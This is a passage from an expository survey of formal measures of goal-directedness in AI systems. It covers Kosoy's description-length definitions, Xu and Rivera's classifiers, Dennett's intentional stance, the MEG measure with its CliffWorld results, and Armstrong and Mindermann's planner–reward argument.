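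Shah replied that this definition is too broad to support an argument that AI is dangerous. Many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez answered that the definition should also cover mice, which have goals but aren't dangerous, and that danger grows with the power of the optimiser in the best model. This answers the objection about danger, but the definition still implies that the laptop has a goal for an owner who doesn't understand it and none for an engineer. Description length seems a better measure because it doesn't depend on what the observer knows about laptops.

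Another reader liked the definition but doubted its practical use. To find out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser, someone has to work out how it would behave and compare that with what many different maximisers would do. By then she could probably directly answer the question she cares about, such as whether the system would deceive people.

### Description length

The description length of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million repetitions of "twitch" have a small K, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. For a policy π or a utility function U, K is the length of the shortest program that takes in a history and returns the action π takes or the value U assigns.

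The indicator function can't be described much more briefly than the policy it encodes. A program for a deterministic policy becomes a program for the indicator function if we add a few lines that compare the robot's action with the prescribed one and return 1 or 0. So K(U) ≤ K(π) + c, where c is the length of the extra lines. Similarly, a program for the indicator function becomes a program for the policy if we add lines that try each available action after any history and take the one that scores 1. So K(π) ≤ K(U) + c, if we choose c large enough to cover both cases. The lengths of the two shortest programs therefore differ by at most c, however complicated the robot is.

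Requiring only that K(U) is small would be a mistake, though. "Choose the action whose name begins with A" takes one line of code, but it is hardly a goal. Human well-being is a goal if anything is, and a program that measured it would be very long. Long functions can also be dangerous. Fernandez imagined a function that describes one particular world in extreme detail and ranks it above all others. A system that really had this goal would have the same reasons to protect itself as a robot that maximised its twitches. So we learn little from the function's length until we compare it with the length of the behaviour it explains.

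### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, made this comparison exact. Her definition covers beliefs as well as wants, because strange beliefs can make any behaviour optimal too. The twitching robot acts rationally if it is certain that anything other than a twitch leads to disaster. Kosoy represents beliefs by a prior, a probability distribution over environments before the agent has observed anything. Her reference point is the Solomonoff prior, ζ₀, which gives some weight to every environment that a program could simulate, and more weight to those with shorter programs.

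A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g, for a positive number g, if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that the following holds for every policy π′:

- If E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here E_ζπ[U] is the expected utility of following π when ζ gives the probabilities of the possible environments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) measures, in bits, how poorly ζ approximates ζ₀. It is zero if the two are the same and infinite if ζ rules out something that ζ₀ allows. The condition is that every policy doing as well as π by this goal needs a program at least g bits longer than the goal and the unusual beliefs combined.

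To test the indicator function, put π itself in the place of π′. Since π does at least as well as itself, the condition applies to it:

- K(π) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g
- so g ≤ K(π) − K(U) − D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ)

For the indicator function, K(U) is at least K(π) − c and the divergence is never negative, so g is at most c, which is about zero.

Suppose a robot's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe and c is 50. With the indicator function, g can be at most 50. If instead a 500-bit utility function and a 100-bit prior fit the robot's behaviour, g can be as high as 9,400, but only if no program shorter than 10,000 bits scores as well on that utility function.

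The inequality also excludes the agent that likes the letter A. Its whole policy is one line long, so K(π) is small, and g can't exceed K(π) because no description length is negative. A system that promotes human well-being can still score highly, even if its goal is long, provided its behaviour takes much longer to describe.

g can be large because a prior at a finite distance from ζ₀ can't rule out any environment that ζ₀ allows, and no program can find the best action for all of those environments at once. If a program could, adding a few lines to a program for the goal and a program for the beliefs would give a short program for the best policy, which would leave nothing over for g. Kosoy at first assumed this was possible and concluded that the definition needed limits on computing time, but she then corrected herself. AIXI, an ideal agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter,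 maximises expected utility under the Solomonoff prior, but its g is infinite and no computer could run it. Every policy that a computer can run has a finite g.

### Difficulties with description length

No program can compute K. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K is above a million. But then a short program would have printed a string that only a program of more than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Producing a short program shows that a description length is small, but there is no general way to show that it is large. A researcher could therefore lower an estimate of g by finding a short program that does as well as π, but couldn't confirm a high estimate by failing to find one.

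Description length also depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for human well-being, that goal is one symbol long. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, so by a standard theorem, switching languages changes K by at most a constant, and the same is true of Kosoy's g. But the constant may be thousands of bits, and two observers who use different languages can then disagree about whether a simple robot has any goal. An earlier measure by Shane Legg and Hutter, which scores a policy by its expected reward under the Solomonoff prior, has no such bound. In a badly chosen language, even AIXI may repeat one action forever because it expects any other to lead to the lowest possible reward forever.

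The penalty for unusual beliefs has a loophole, because the divergence penalises a prior for neglecting an environment but barely penalises it for adding one. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 left or right moves copied from a list of coin tosses. Let ζ give half its weight to ζ₀ and half to one extra environment, in which these moves open a door to lasting reward and any others lock it permanently. Every environment keeps at least half the weight it had under ζ₀, so the divergence is at most 1 bit. The utility function is short, because it only has to reward an open door, with a discount slow enough that the first 10,000 steps hardly matter. Any policy that does as well as the robot must reproduce the 10,000 moves, so g is close to 10,000 even though the robot only copies coin tosses.

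Kosoy's later version doesn't have this loophole. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, she proposed what she called an algorithmic descriptive agency measure, or ADAM:

- g(π) = the maximum, over all U and M, of [the smallest K(π′) among policies π′ that do at least as well as π, minus K(U, M)]

M is a programming language that determines a Solomonoff prior, and K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that produces both U and M. A language that strongly favoured the environment with the door would have to contain the robot's 10,000 moves, so K(U, M) would also be about 10,000 and the score would fall to almost zero. Kosoy suggests interpreting g(π) as the number of bits in the description of π that contribute to its agency. She conjectures that most random policies score low.

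Kosoy also uses ADAM to ask what a system's goal is. If the prior is known, the candidates are the utility functions that maximize the expression or come close. The indicator function usually isn't among them, because it brings the expression down to about zero. She expects this to work only for policies with a high g, and writes that there is no canonical way to give a utility function to a rock. The question is unsettled even for AIXI. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions with the same AIXI policy must be nearly equivalent in a certain technical sense. The conjecture was false as stated, but other versions remain open. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that when a system makes mistakes, simplicity also can't separate what the system wants from how badly it chooses.

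### The short planner

Systems that plan by brute force pose a different problem. A reader commenting on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggested that some very agentic programs may score low because explicit optimisation algorithms are short.

Minimax search, for example, generates the complete tree of a game and works backwards from the final positions to find the best move. The code fits on a page and is the same for noughts and crosses as for chess; only the rules supplied to it are longer for chess. With unlimited time it would play perfect chess, and every move would be aimed at winning. But its program contains little more than the rules, the definition of a win and the search, so K(π) and g are both small.

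Other players get a low score too. Kosoy's condition covers every policy that does at least as well as π, and perfect play does at least as well as any real chess program. So if the prior is nearly certain that the game is chess, even a neural network with a hundred million learned weights can't get a high g for the goal of winning, because the short planner would beat it given enough time.

Kosoy's resource-bounded version replaces K with a measure C, a weighted sum of five quantities: the length of a program that builds the system's decision circuit, the time and memory needed to build the circuit, and the time and memory the circuit needs for each decision. The time and memory for building the circuit correspond roughly to the resources used in training. Using C makes positive scores possible on ordinary tasks, because solving a problem often takes far more resources than stating it. One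 line of code can define the exit of a maze as good, but finding the exit may take a long search.

The planner is now penalized for the time it spends searching, though perhaps not by much. Kosoy takes logarithms of the times, so with a weight of 1 on time, a search through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to the penalty as n extra bits of program. Chess has very roughly 2¹⁵⁰ possible positions, so searching all of them, which no machine could finish, would add only about 150. A higher weight would add more, but the definition leaves the weight open. Kosoy uses this to define another possible measure, the lowest weight at which a policy becomes perfectly goal-directed, meaning that no finite machine can match its expected utility.

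None of these definitions is enough to support the arguments about dangerous AI. Someone who uses a simplicity condition to predict that advanced systems will have goals also needs to show that simple utility functions will explain those systems' behaviour better than simple policies do. Coherence arguments don't show this. It is an empirical claim, and researchers would need a measure they can compute to test it.

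### Random rewards and sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed one. Instead of looking for the single best utility function, they ask how large a share of reward functions would make a policy optimal or nearly optimal. They compare three ways of generating a policy:

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS): choose an action at random for each state.
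- Uniform reward sampling (URS): choose a random reward for each state or transition, then find a near-optimal policy for those rewards.
- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS): choose random rewards for a few states or transitions, set the rest to nearly zero, then find a near-optimal policy.

The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is a likelihood ratio:

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | URS) / P(π₀ | UPS)

The robot in the house with two rooms has four policies, so UPS gives each a probability of 1/4. Suppose URS attaches a random reward to each room. Half the time the best policy is to go to the left room and remain there, and half the time it is to go to the right room and remain there, so each of these policies has G = (1/2) / (1/4) = 2. "Always stay" and "always switch" are optimal only when the rooms are worth exactly the same, which has probability zero, so both have G = 0. This agrees with the earlier conclusion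 about this house, without a separate clause against indifference. If rewards attach to transitions instead, some of them favour always switching, but they count only in proportion to how often URS samples them.

USS adds a preference for simple functions. Xu and Rivera treat sparsity as a form of simplicity because a sparse reward can be described with only a few numbers. They also expect sparse rewards to select for far-sighted policies, since a system may have to take many unrewarded steps to reach a reward. To measure this, they either replace URS with USS in the ratio or compare the two directly.

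Even a small MDP has too many policies to count this way. One with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million. Xu and Rivera therefore generate equal numbers of policies with URS and UPS and train a classifier to guess which method produced each one. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of coming from URS, Bayes' rule gives G = p / (1 − p). A policy with p = 0.5 has G = 1, and one with p = 0.9 has G = 9.

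In their main experiment, they generated 10,000 MDPs of this size, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each action in a given state always had the same result, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that leaves the system where it is. They solved half of the MDPs for random rewards and gave the other half random policies. Then they trained two kinds of classifier on features of the policies. The most useful feature was the number of self-loops, followed by the number of other states within reach along the policy's path, then the distance to the loop where the policy ends up. Policies that looked more goal-directed took fewer self-loops and kept more options open. Combining the features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression.

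These results fit earlier work showing that optimal policies tend to keep options open. But a classifier that relies on self-loops can be badly wrong. The robot that always switches rooms never takes a self-loop, so such a classifier would rate it highly, even though its G is zero when rewards attach to rooms. The robot that goes to the better room and stays there takes a self-loop at every step after it arrives.

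The method also needs the right kind of environment. When Xu and Rivera used MDPs with random transitions and no guaranteed self-loops, 10,000 random reward functions produced nearly 10,000 different best policies. The most common policy appeared between one and three times, and sparser rewards made no difference. If these MDPs also had about a million policies, the test was too small to show much, because even a policy ten times as likely as the average would appear in only about one in ten such runs. In the MDPs with self-loops, the classifiers could distinguish solved policies from random ones, but not sparse rewards from dense ones.

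### What the classifiers may have detected

Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states and 6 actions, in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and take them to the right place. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, where about five states carried a reward, and 50 on dense rewards. Graph neural networks learned to tell the two groups apart, but it was less clear what the networks had learned.

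Xu and Rivera also tested their classifiers on policies that should have looked aimless. They took policies trained on the normal Taxi task and changed 70 to 80 actions at random, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings hardly changed. They then swapped north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off throughout each policy. A taxi that stayed put usually still did after the swap. A taxi that drove away from its passenger got the same rating as one that drove towards them. Xu and Rivera concluded that their classifiers were measuring something other than coherence in Wentworth's sense, such as how often a policy stays in the same state.

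Xu and Rivera also had reason to question Wentworth's standard, since ordinary Taxi policies moved further from it during training. But the reversed-taxi result is hard to dismiss, because any measure of a goal should change when a system starts doing the opposite at every step. Xu and Rivera described these experiments as inconclusive and put them in an appendix. They also pointed out that there is no agreed list of goal-directed and aimless policies to check a classifier against.

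The last experiment used Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. Xu and Rivera trained copies of it further on school mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and others from one or ten random tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. On models trained on a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier ranked the one-token models as the most sparse, then the ten-token models, then the models trained on every token. Its accuracy on that last group was above 70 per cent. In a more tentative test, it classed a model trained on people's preferences between answers as sparse with about 66 per cent accuracy.

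This probably has little to do with goals. A sparse reward function rewards different things from a dense one, so it can make different behaviour optimal. But a training signal from one random token is, on average, the same as the signal from all of them, only noisier. All the copies were therefore learning to predict the same text, and the classifier may have detected the amount of noise in their training. Xu and Rivera warn that it may have picked up quirks of the fine-tuning process, and they tested only one type of model.

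Sparsity is also a rough stand-in for simplicity. "One point for every clean tile" is short to write but not sparse, because it gives points almost everywhere in a clean house. Five random rewards on five arbitrary taxi states are sparse but don't resemble anything a person would call a goal. Xu and Rivera suggest that later work could use compressibility instead of sparsity, and define rewards over human concepts instead of an environment's raw states.

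*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which introduced MEG, mentions their work as a related paper that appeared after *Measuring Goal-Directedness* had been accepted. It also describes an older method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which gives shorter utility functions more weight when it compares agents with devices. MEG does not limit a function's length or sparsity.

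## The goal must predict behaviour better than a rival explanation

A short utility function can fit a system perfectly and still be useless if there was already an easy way to predict what the system does. Fernandez accounted for this by making efficient prediction the test of a goal. The idea goes back to Dennett, and AI researchers have turned it into measures that a computer can calculate, at least for small worlds.

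### Dennett's three stances

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at where it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (If the clock is full of liquid helium, one has to go back to physics.)

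Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a thing treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess opponent, for example, usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have anything to recommend them. Assuming that the opponent wants to win rules out most of the moves, even when it can't single out one. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires.

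Dennett then asks whether that excludes anything. The lectern in his lecture room could be treated as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett disqualifies it because the stance adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and he chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The indicator function fails in the same way.

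This test seems to depend on who is predicting. The laptop that had a goal for its owner but none for an engineer was a mild case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick raised an extreme one. Suppose Martians could predict every human movement from physics alone. They wouldn't need the intentional stance, so from their point of view people would apparently have no beliefs or desires. Dennett replied that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Martians who predicted every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors would still miss something if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

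Dennett's reply makes the success of the stance objective, but the Martians still gain no accuracy from it. If the stance is better for them, it must be because it takes less effort to use. Dennett had already allowed for this advantage. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an earlier passage in which he counts some computers as intentional systems because their behaviour is "most efficiently predicted" from the stance. A formal version therefore has to specify which rival explanations count and how much to penalise each one for its complexity.

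*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, does not compare the goal with a rival explanation. It requires only that a system's internal dynamics be consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs about things it can't see and acts on them to reach a goal. But if we consider only outward behaviour, consistency rules nothing out. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), McGregor, timorl and Virgo interpret a system by imagining an environment, which represents its beliefs, and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's policy maximises the chance that success occurs at least once. They show that every system has such an interpretation, if only a trivial one, and that every deterministic system has one under which its policy is the only optimal policy. This suits their purpose, which is to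 study all the ways someone could treat a system as an agent. But anyone who wants to distinguish a chess program from a twitching robot must also compare the goal with a rival explanation.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of description. A device description directly specifies the system's output after each history. An agent description specifies a utility function, and the observer must work out which outputs would serve it.

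A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because the idea that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, even though it only reacts to the current board. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is one short sentence. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

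The observer starts by giving each kind of description a probability of one half. Let M_d be the probability that devices, on a weighted average, would have produced the observed outputs, and let M_g be the same for agents. Then:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter moves a triangle around the grid, and the observer judges its path. A device chooses its next move based on what is directly in front of it and the direction it last moved. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules a device could follow. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and takes a shortest route to it. Both may occasionally make mistakes.

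The scores below are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
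| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight run to the magenta balloon makes an agent more than 900 times as likely as a device. The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because that balloon was hard to reach, so a device would have been unlikely to get there at all.

The verdicts depend on which descriptions are available to the observer. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When agents had to keep one goal throughout, the agent score was 92.1 and the device score was 64.5, so the triangle looked like a device. When the observer allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the verdict reversed. The wall-follower might also have done better as an agent if the list of goals had included "avoid walls", but it included only the four balloons.

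The random path shows a different limitation. The observer concludes with 92% confidence that the path came from a device, but only because it has just two descriptions to choose from. Guessing each of the 100 moves with equal probability would have scored 100 × log 4, or about 138.6, which is better than the score of either description.

A larger world has too many possible devices and goals to list by hand, so Orseau and colleagues considered the Solomonoff prior, which gives a device with a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ. If the same weighting applies to utility functions, the indicator function doesn't help the agent description, because it needs about as many bits as the device program it copies. But a device program can also be a planner with a goal written into it, so the observer can redescribe any agent as a device by adding only the planner's fixed length. The evidence for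 an agent can then never exceed that fixed amount, however long the observer watches.

If devices were also penalised for computing time, the planner would receive a large penalty. But agent descriptions are not penalised for the time they spend planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggested doubling the length penalty on utility functions. Nothing in the observed system determines how large these penalties should be.

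### How MEG works

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the trillions of devices with a single rival, which is to guess every action with equal probability. To calculate MEG:

1. Fix a utility function U and the decisions to be explained.
2. Find every expected utility that some policy could attain, from the worst to the best.
3. For each of these values, find the most random policy that attains it.
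4. From these policies, choose the one that best predicts the system, meaning the one that gives its actions the highest average log-probability.
5. Subtract the average log-probability that uniform guessing gives to the same actions.

Including every attainable value, not just the best one, means that a clumsy system can still have a goal. Taking the most random policy at each value ensures that the prediction depends only on the goal.

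The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse observes where the cheese is, then goes left or right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Other policies also have an expected utility of 0.6. For example, a mouse could always find the cheese on the left but go the right way only 60% of the time when the cheese is on the right. That mouse favours one side, which a desire for cheese doesn't explain. The most random policy treats the two sides alike, and has the form:

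P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse tosses a coin, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more reliably. To match the observed 80%, we need e^2β = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69. (The paper labels the fitted policy 0.8, but that is its chance of reaching the cheese, and its expected utility is 0.6.) The score is then:

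- Fitted policy: 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50
- Uniform guessing: log ½ = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite. The fitted policy predicts every move with certainty and scores 0, so MEG is 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. For a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin, MEG is 0.

MEG can be read as an amount of evidence. Each run by the perfect mouse doubles the odds that it is after the cheese rather than moving at random, because e^0.69 is about 2. Ten runs multiply the odds by about 1,000, while ten runs by the 80% mouse typically multiply them by only about 7. The maximum score is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision, so larger tasks can provide more evidence.

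When a task has many steps, an algorithm called soft value iteration finds the most random policies by working backwards from the last step. The best β is the one at which the fitted policy has the same expected utility as the system. A program can therefore start with any β, raise it if the system does better than the fitted policy, lower it if the system does worse, and repeat.

When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. For the mouse, the class might be all functions of whether it gets the cheese. Such a function can favour getting the cheese, favour not getting it, or be indifferent, so there are only three cases to check.

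### Scale, influence and intermediate goals

The first two of these cases can stand for infinitely many functions because multiplying a utility function by a non-zero number or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG. Maximum causal entropy, the standard inverse reinforcement learning method that MEG adapts, lacks this property if one simply inserts a known utility function, because this in effect fixes β at 1. The perfect mouse's moves then have an average log-probability of −0.13 under U but −0.018 under 2U, so doubling the utilities makes the mouse seem to want the cheese more. MEG fits β separately for each function, so doubling U halves β and leaves the prediction unchanged.

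A system also scores 0 on any utility function that it can't affect. If the mouse's choice makes no difference to U, every policy has the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that expected utility is uniform guessing. MEG then subtracts the score of uniform guessing from itself, which gives 0. Constant functions score 0 for the same reason, so MEG needs no extra clause against indifference.

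The result on intermediate goals concerns systems that act now for the sake of something later. If what a mouse does today affects next week only through tomorrow's state, then its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's. This is because any utility function on next week's states can be turned into one on tomorrow's states by giving each of tomorrow's states the expected utility that follows from it. The new function assigns every policy the same expected utility as the old one, so it leads to the same most random policies and predicts equally well.

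An observer who suspects a long-term plan therefore doesn't have to wait for it to finish, which is convenient for safety testing. But for the same reason, MEG can't show whether a system pursues something for its own sake or as a step towards something else. "Tomorrow's state" also has to include everything through which today's choice could matter, which may be far more than anyone can record.

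### The CliffWorld experiments

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. It gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. With a probability of 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than it intended, so walking close to the cliff is risky.

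The experimenters scored each policy in two ways. They used the environment's reward as the utility function, and they also used a small neural network to search for the function of the agent's position that gave the highest score.

In the first experiment, the policies were ε-greedy, which means that the agent takes the best action most of the time and acts at random with probability ε. Scores fell as the agent became more erratic:

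| ε | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

The first row is surprising because an agent that is nearly optimal for the environment's reward scores about eleven times as high for another function as for that reward. Part of the reason may be how MEG models mistakes. Its fitted policies make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose little, while an ε-greedy agent is as likely to make a mistake beside the cliff as anywhere else. A function that penalises the cliff heavily therefore predicts such an agent badly, and training the network could find a function that predicts it better.

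The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four. For the environment's reward, MEG fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When many policies succeed, success is weaker evidence that a system was trying. But for the best function found, the score stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. The optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the reward it was optimal for. A system can therefore score high for a narrow goal even if its designers would have been satisfied with a much broader one.

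The network's search was also imperfect. With one goal square, it scored 34.3 on average, below the 37.8 for the environment's reward, even though that reward is itself a function of position. The paper warns that scores from this kind of search are only lower bounds.

### What the choice of variables costs

If utility could depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the maximum MEG, because a utility function could assign 1 to the actions the policy chooses and 0 to all others. The observer avoids this by choosing which variables utility may depend on and leaving the actions out.

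The measure gives the results we would hope for in the house with two rooms. Suppose the robot starts in a random room and makes one choice, and utility may depend only on where it ends up. A robot that always goes to the left room scores 0.69. A robot that always switches rooms scores 0, because it ends up in each room half the time, so no preference between the rooms predicts what it will do.

But suppose the observer also records the room in which the robot started. Utility can then depend on whether the robot ends up in a different room. That utility function includes no action, yet the robot that always switches gets 0.69. The calculation is the same as for the perfect mouse, with "reaches the other room" in place of "reaches the cheese". The only difference is that most people think cheese is a more likely thing to want, and whoever chooses the variables for MEG makes that judgement.

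The opposite error is to leave out a variable that matters. A researcher who recorded only whether the perfect mouse ended up on the left or the right would give it a score of 0, since it goes to each side equally often. A low score therefore shows only that the variables measured provide no evidence of a goal. Language models are especially hard to measure because the text a model writes is its action, so measuring MEG with respect to that text would reveal very little. A researcher would have to guess what the model might be using the text to achieve, such as changing a reader's opinions, and measure that.

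The score also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two robots might have identical policies except that one starts by going through the left door and the other through the right. If the left door leads to a maze with cheese and the right door to an empty hall, the robots will spend their time in different places and could get very different scores. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that intervening on the system's surroundings might separate real goals from accidental ones, but leaves this to later work. It also notes that computing MEG requires being able to run different policies in the environment, so recordings of behaviour are not enough.

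These conditions are hard to meet outside a small grid. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) acknowledges that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything and can design the environments, and the agent both maximises utility and generalises to new environments perfectly. It describes these assumptions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

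A system that does as badly as possible by a utility function gets the same MEG score as one that does as well as possible. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also gets 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour just as well. This is partly reasonable, since a mouse that reliably avoids cheese isn't moving at random. But it means that MEG for a given utility function can fail the test that Xu and Rivera set their classifiers when they reversed the taxis. The paper suggests making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance, but keeps the unsigned version for simplicity.

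### A grid without cheese, a black hole and a stone

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that MEG's definition also fails in some very simple cases. In one, they remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. No route is then better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one pursuing cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would be goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

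The no-influence result seems to answer this. Every policy has the same expected utility, so MEG is 0 whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this result, but they point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, and conclude that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But MEG measures how much a goal improves predictions, not how close a system comes to the best available score, and here the goal doesn't improve any prediction. They are right that a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no desire for cheese. A hungry mouse that searches every corner of the empty grid gets the same 0 as a mouse that wanders about, and an observer would need another variable, such as the number of corners visited, to tell them apart.

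In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether the no-influence result applies depends on how someone sets up the model. As stated, the result requires that the mouse's choices have no causal path to anything that utility depends on, and there is such a path if the model records the mouse's route into the hole. But the proof needs only that every policy has the same expected utility. This is still true if all routes into the hole are worth the same, so MEG is still 0. The score can be positive only if the observer allows some routes to be worth more than others. Rajcic and Søgaard take the dependence on such choices as one reason to doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

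Their remaining example is a stone that craves cheese but can't move. They accept that the no-influence result may already deal with it, and it does if the model gives the stone only one action, or several actions that have no effect. But someone could also model the stone as having three actions, "stay", "go left" and "go right", that would all work if it ever took them. The stone always stays, and that is the only best action for the goal of staying put, so it gets log 3, the highest possible score, for that goal. The no-influence result doesn't apply because the actions do affect where the stone ends up.

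This is the same case as Dennett's lectern, which he excluded because everyone could already predict that it would do nothing. MEG can't exclude it on those grounds, because its only rival explanation is uniform guessing, which predicts a lectern very poorly. *Agents and Devices* does include a suitable rival, since "never moves" is about as simple as a device description can be.

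## What a system wants must be separated from how well it chooses

Suppose Ann loses twenty chess games in a row to her nephew. She could be a poor player who wants to win, or a strong player who wants to lose because the boy is seven and cries easily. MEG would give both goals the same score, because it doesn't distinguish between doing well and doing badly by a utility function. An observer who assumed Ann was skilled would conclude that she wants to lose.

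One remedy is to explain Ann's behaviour in two parts. A reward function represents what she wants, and a planner turns it into actions, well or badly. If the explanation has no planner, an observer has to treat every mistake as something Ann wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this split formal. They define a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). All of Ann's skill, biases and blind spots belong to p. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π completely, including what Ann would do in positions she will never reach, so more observation can't help separate p from R.

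If any planner is allowed, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives will return π for R. So we can't tell from Ann's chess moves alone whether she wants to win, to lose or to keep her bishops on white squares. Whatever a system acting on her behalf does, she might have a reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

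### Three explanations that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out a planner that ignores its reward function, even though such a planner looks contrived. They start with three pairs of a planner and a reward function that anyone can build from any policy. The planners in these pairs consider only the reward for the next action. Suppose in some position Ann moves her queen to a square where her nephew can take it.

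| Planner | Reward for the move Ann makes | Reward for any other move | Move the planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | The one with the highest reward |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | The one with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Ann's move, whatever the rewards are |

The perfect planner is paired with the indicator function, so Ann gives her queen away because she wanted to. The perverse planner is paired with the negative of the indicator function, so she wanted to do anything else and chose the wrong move, as she does every time. With the indifferent planner, she wants nothing and plays from a fixed list. All three pairs produce the same queen move, and the same move in every other position.

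### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended pair

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by description length K. A program for a pair becomes a program for the policy if we add a line that applies the planner to the reward function. So for every compatible pair,

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

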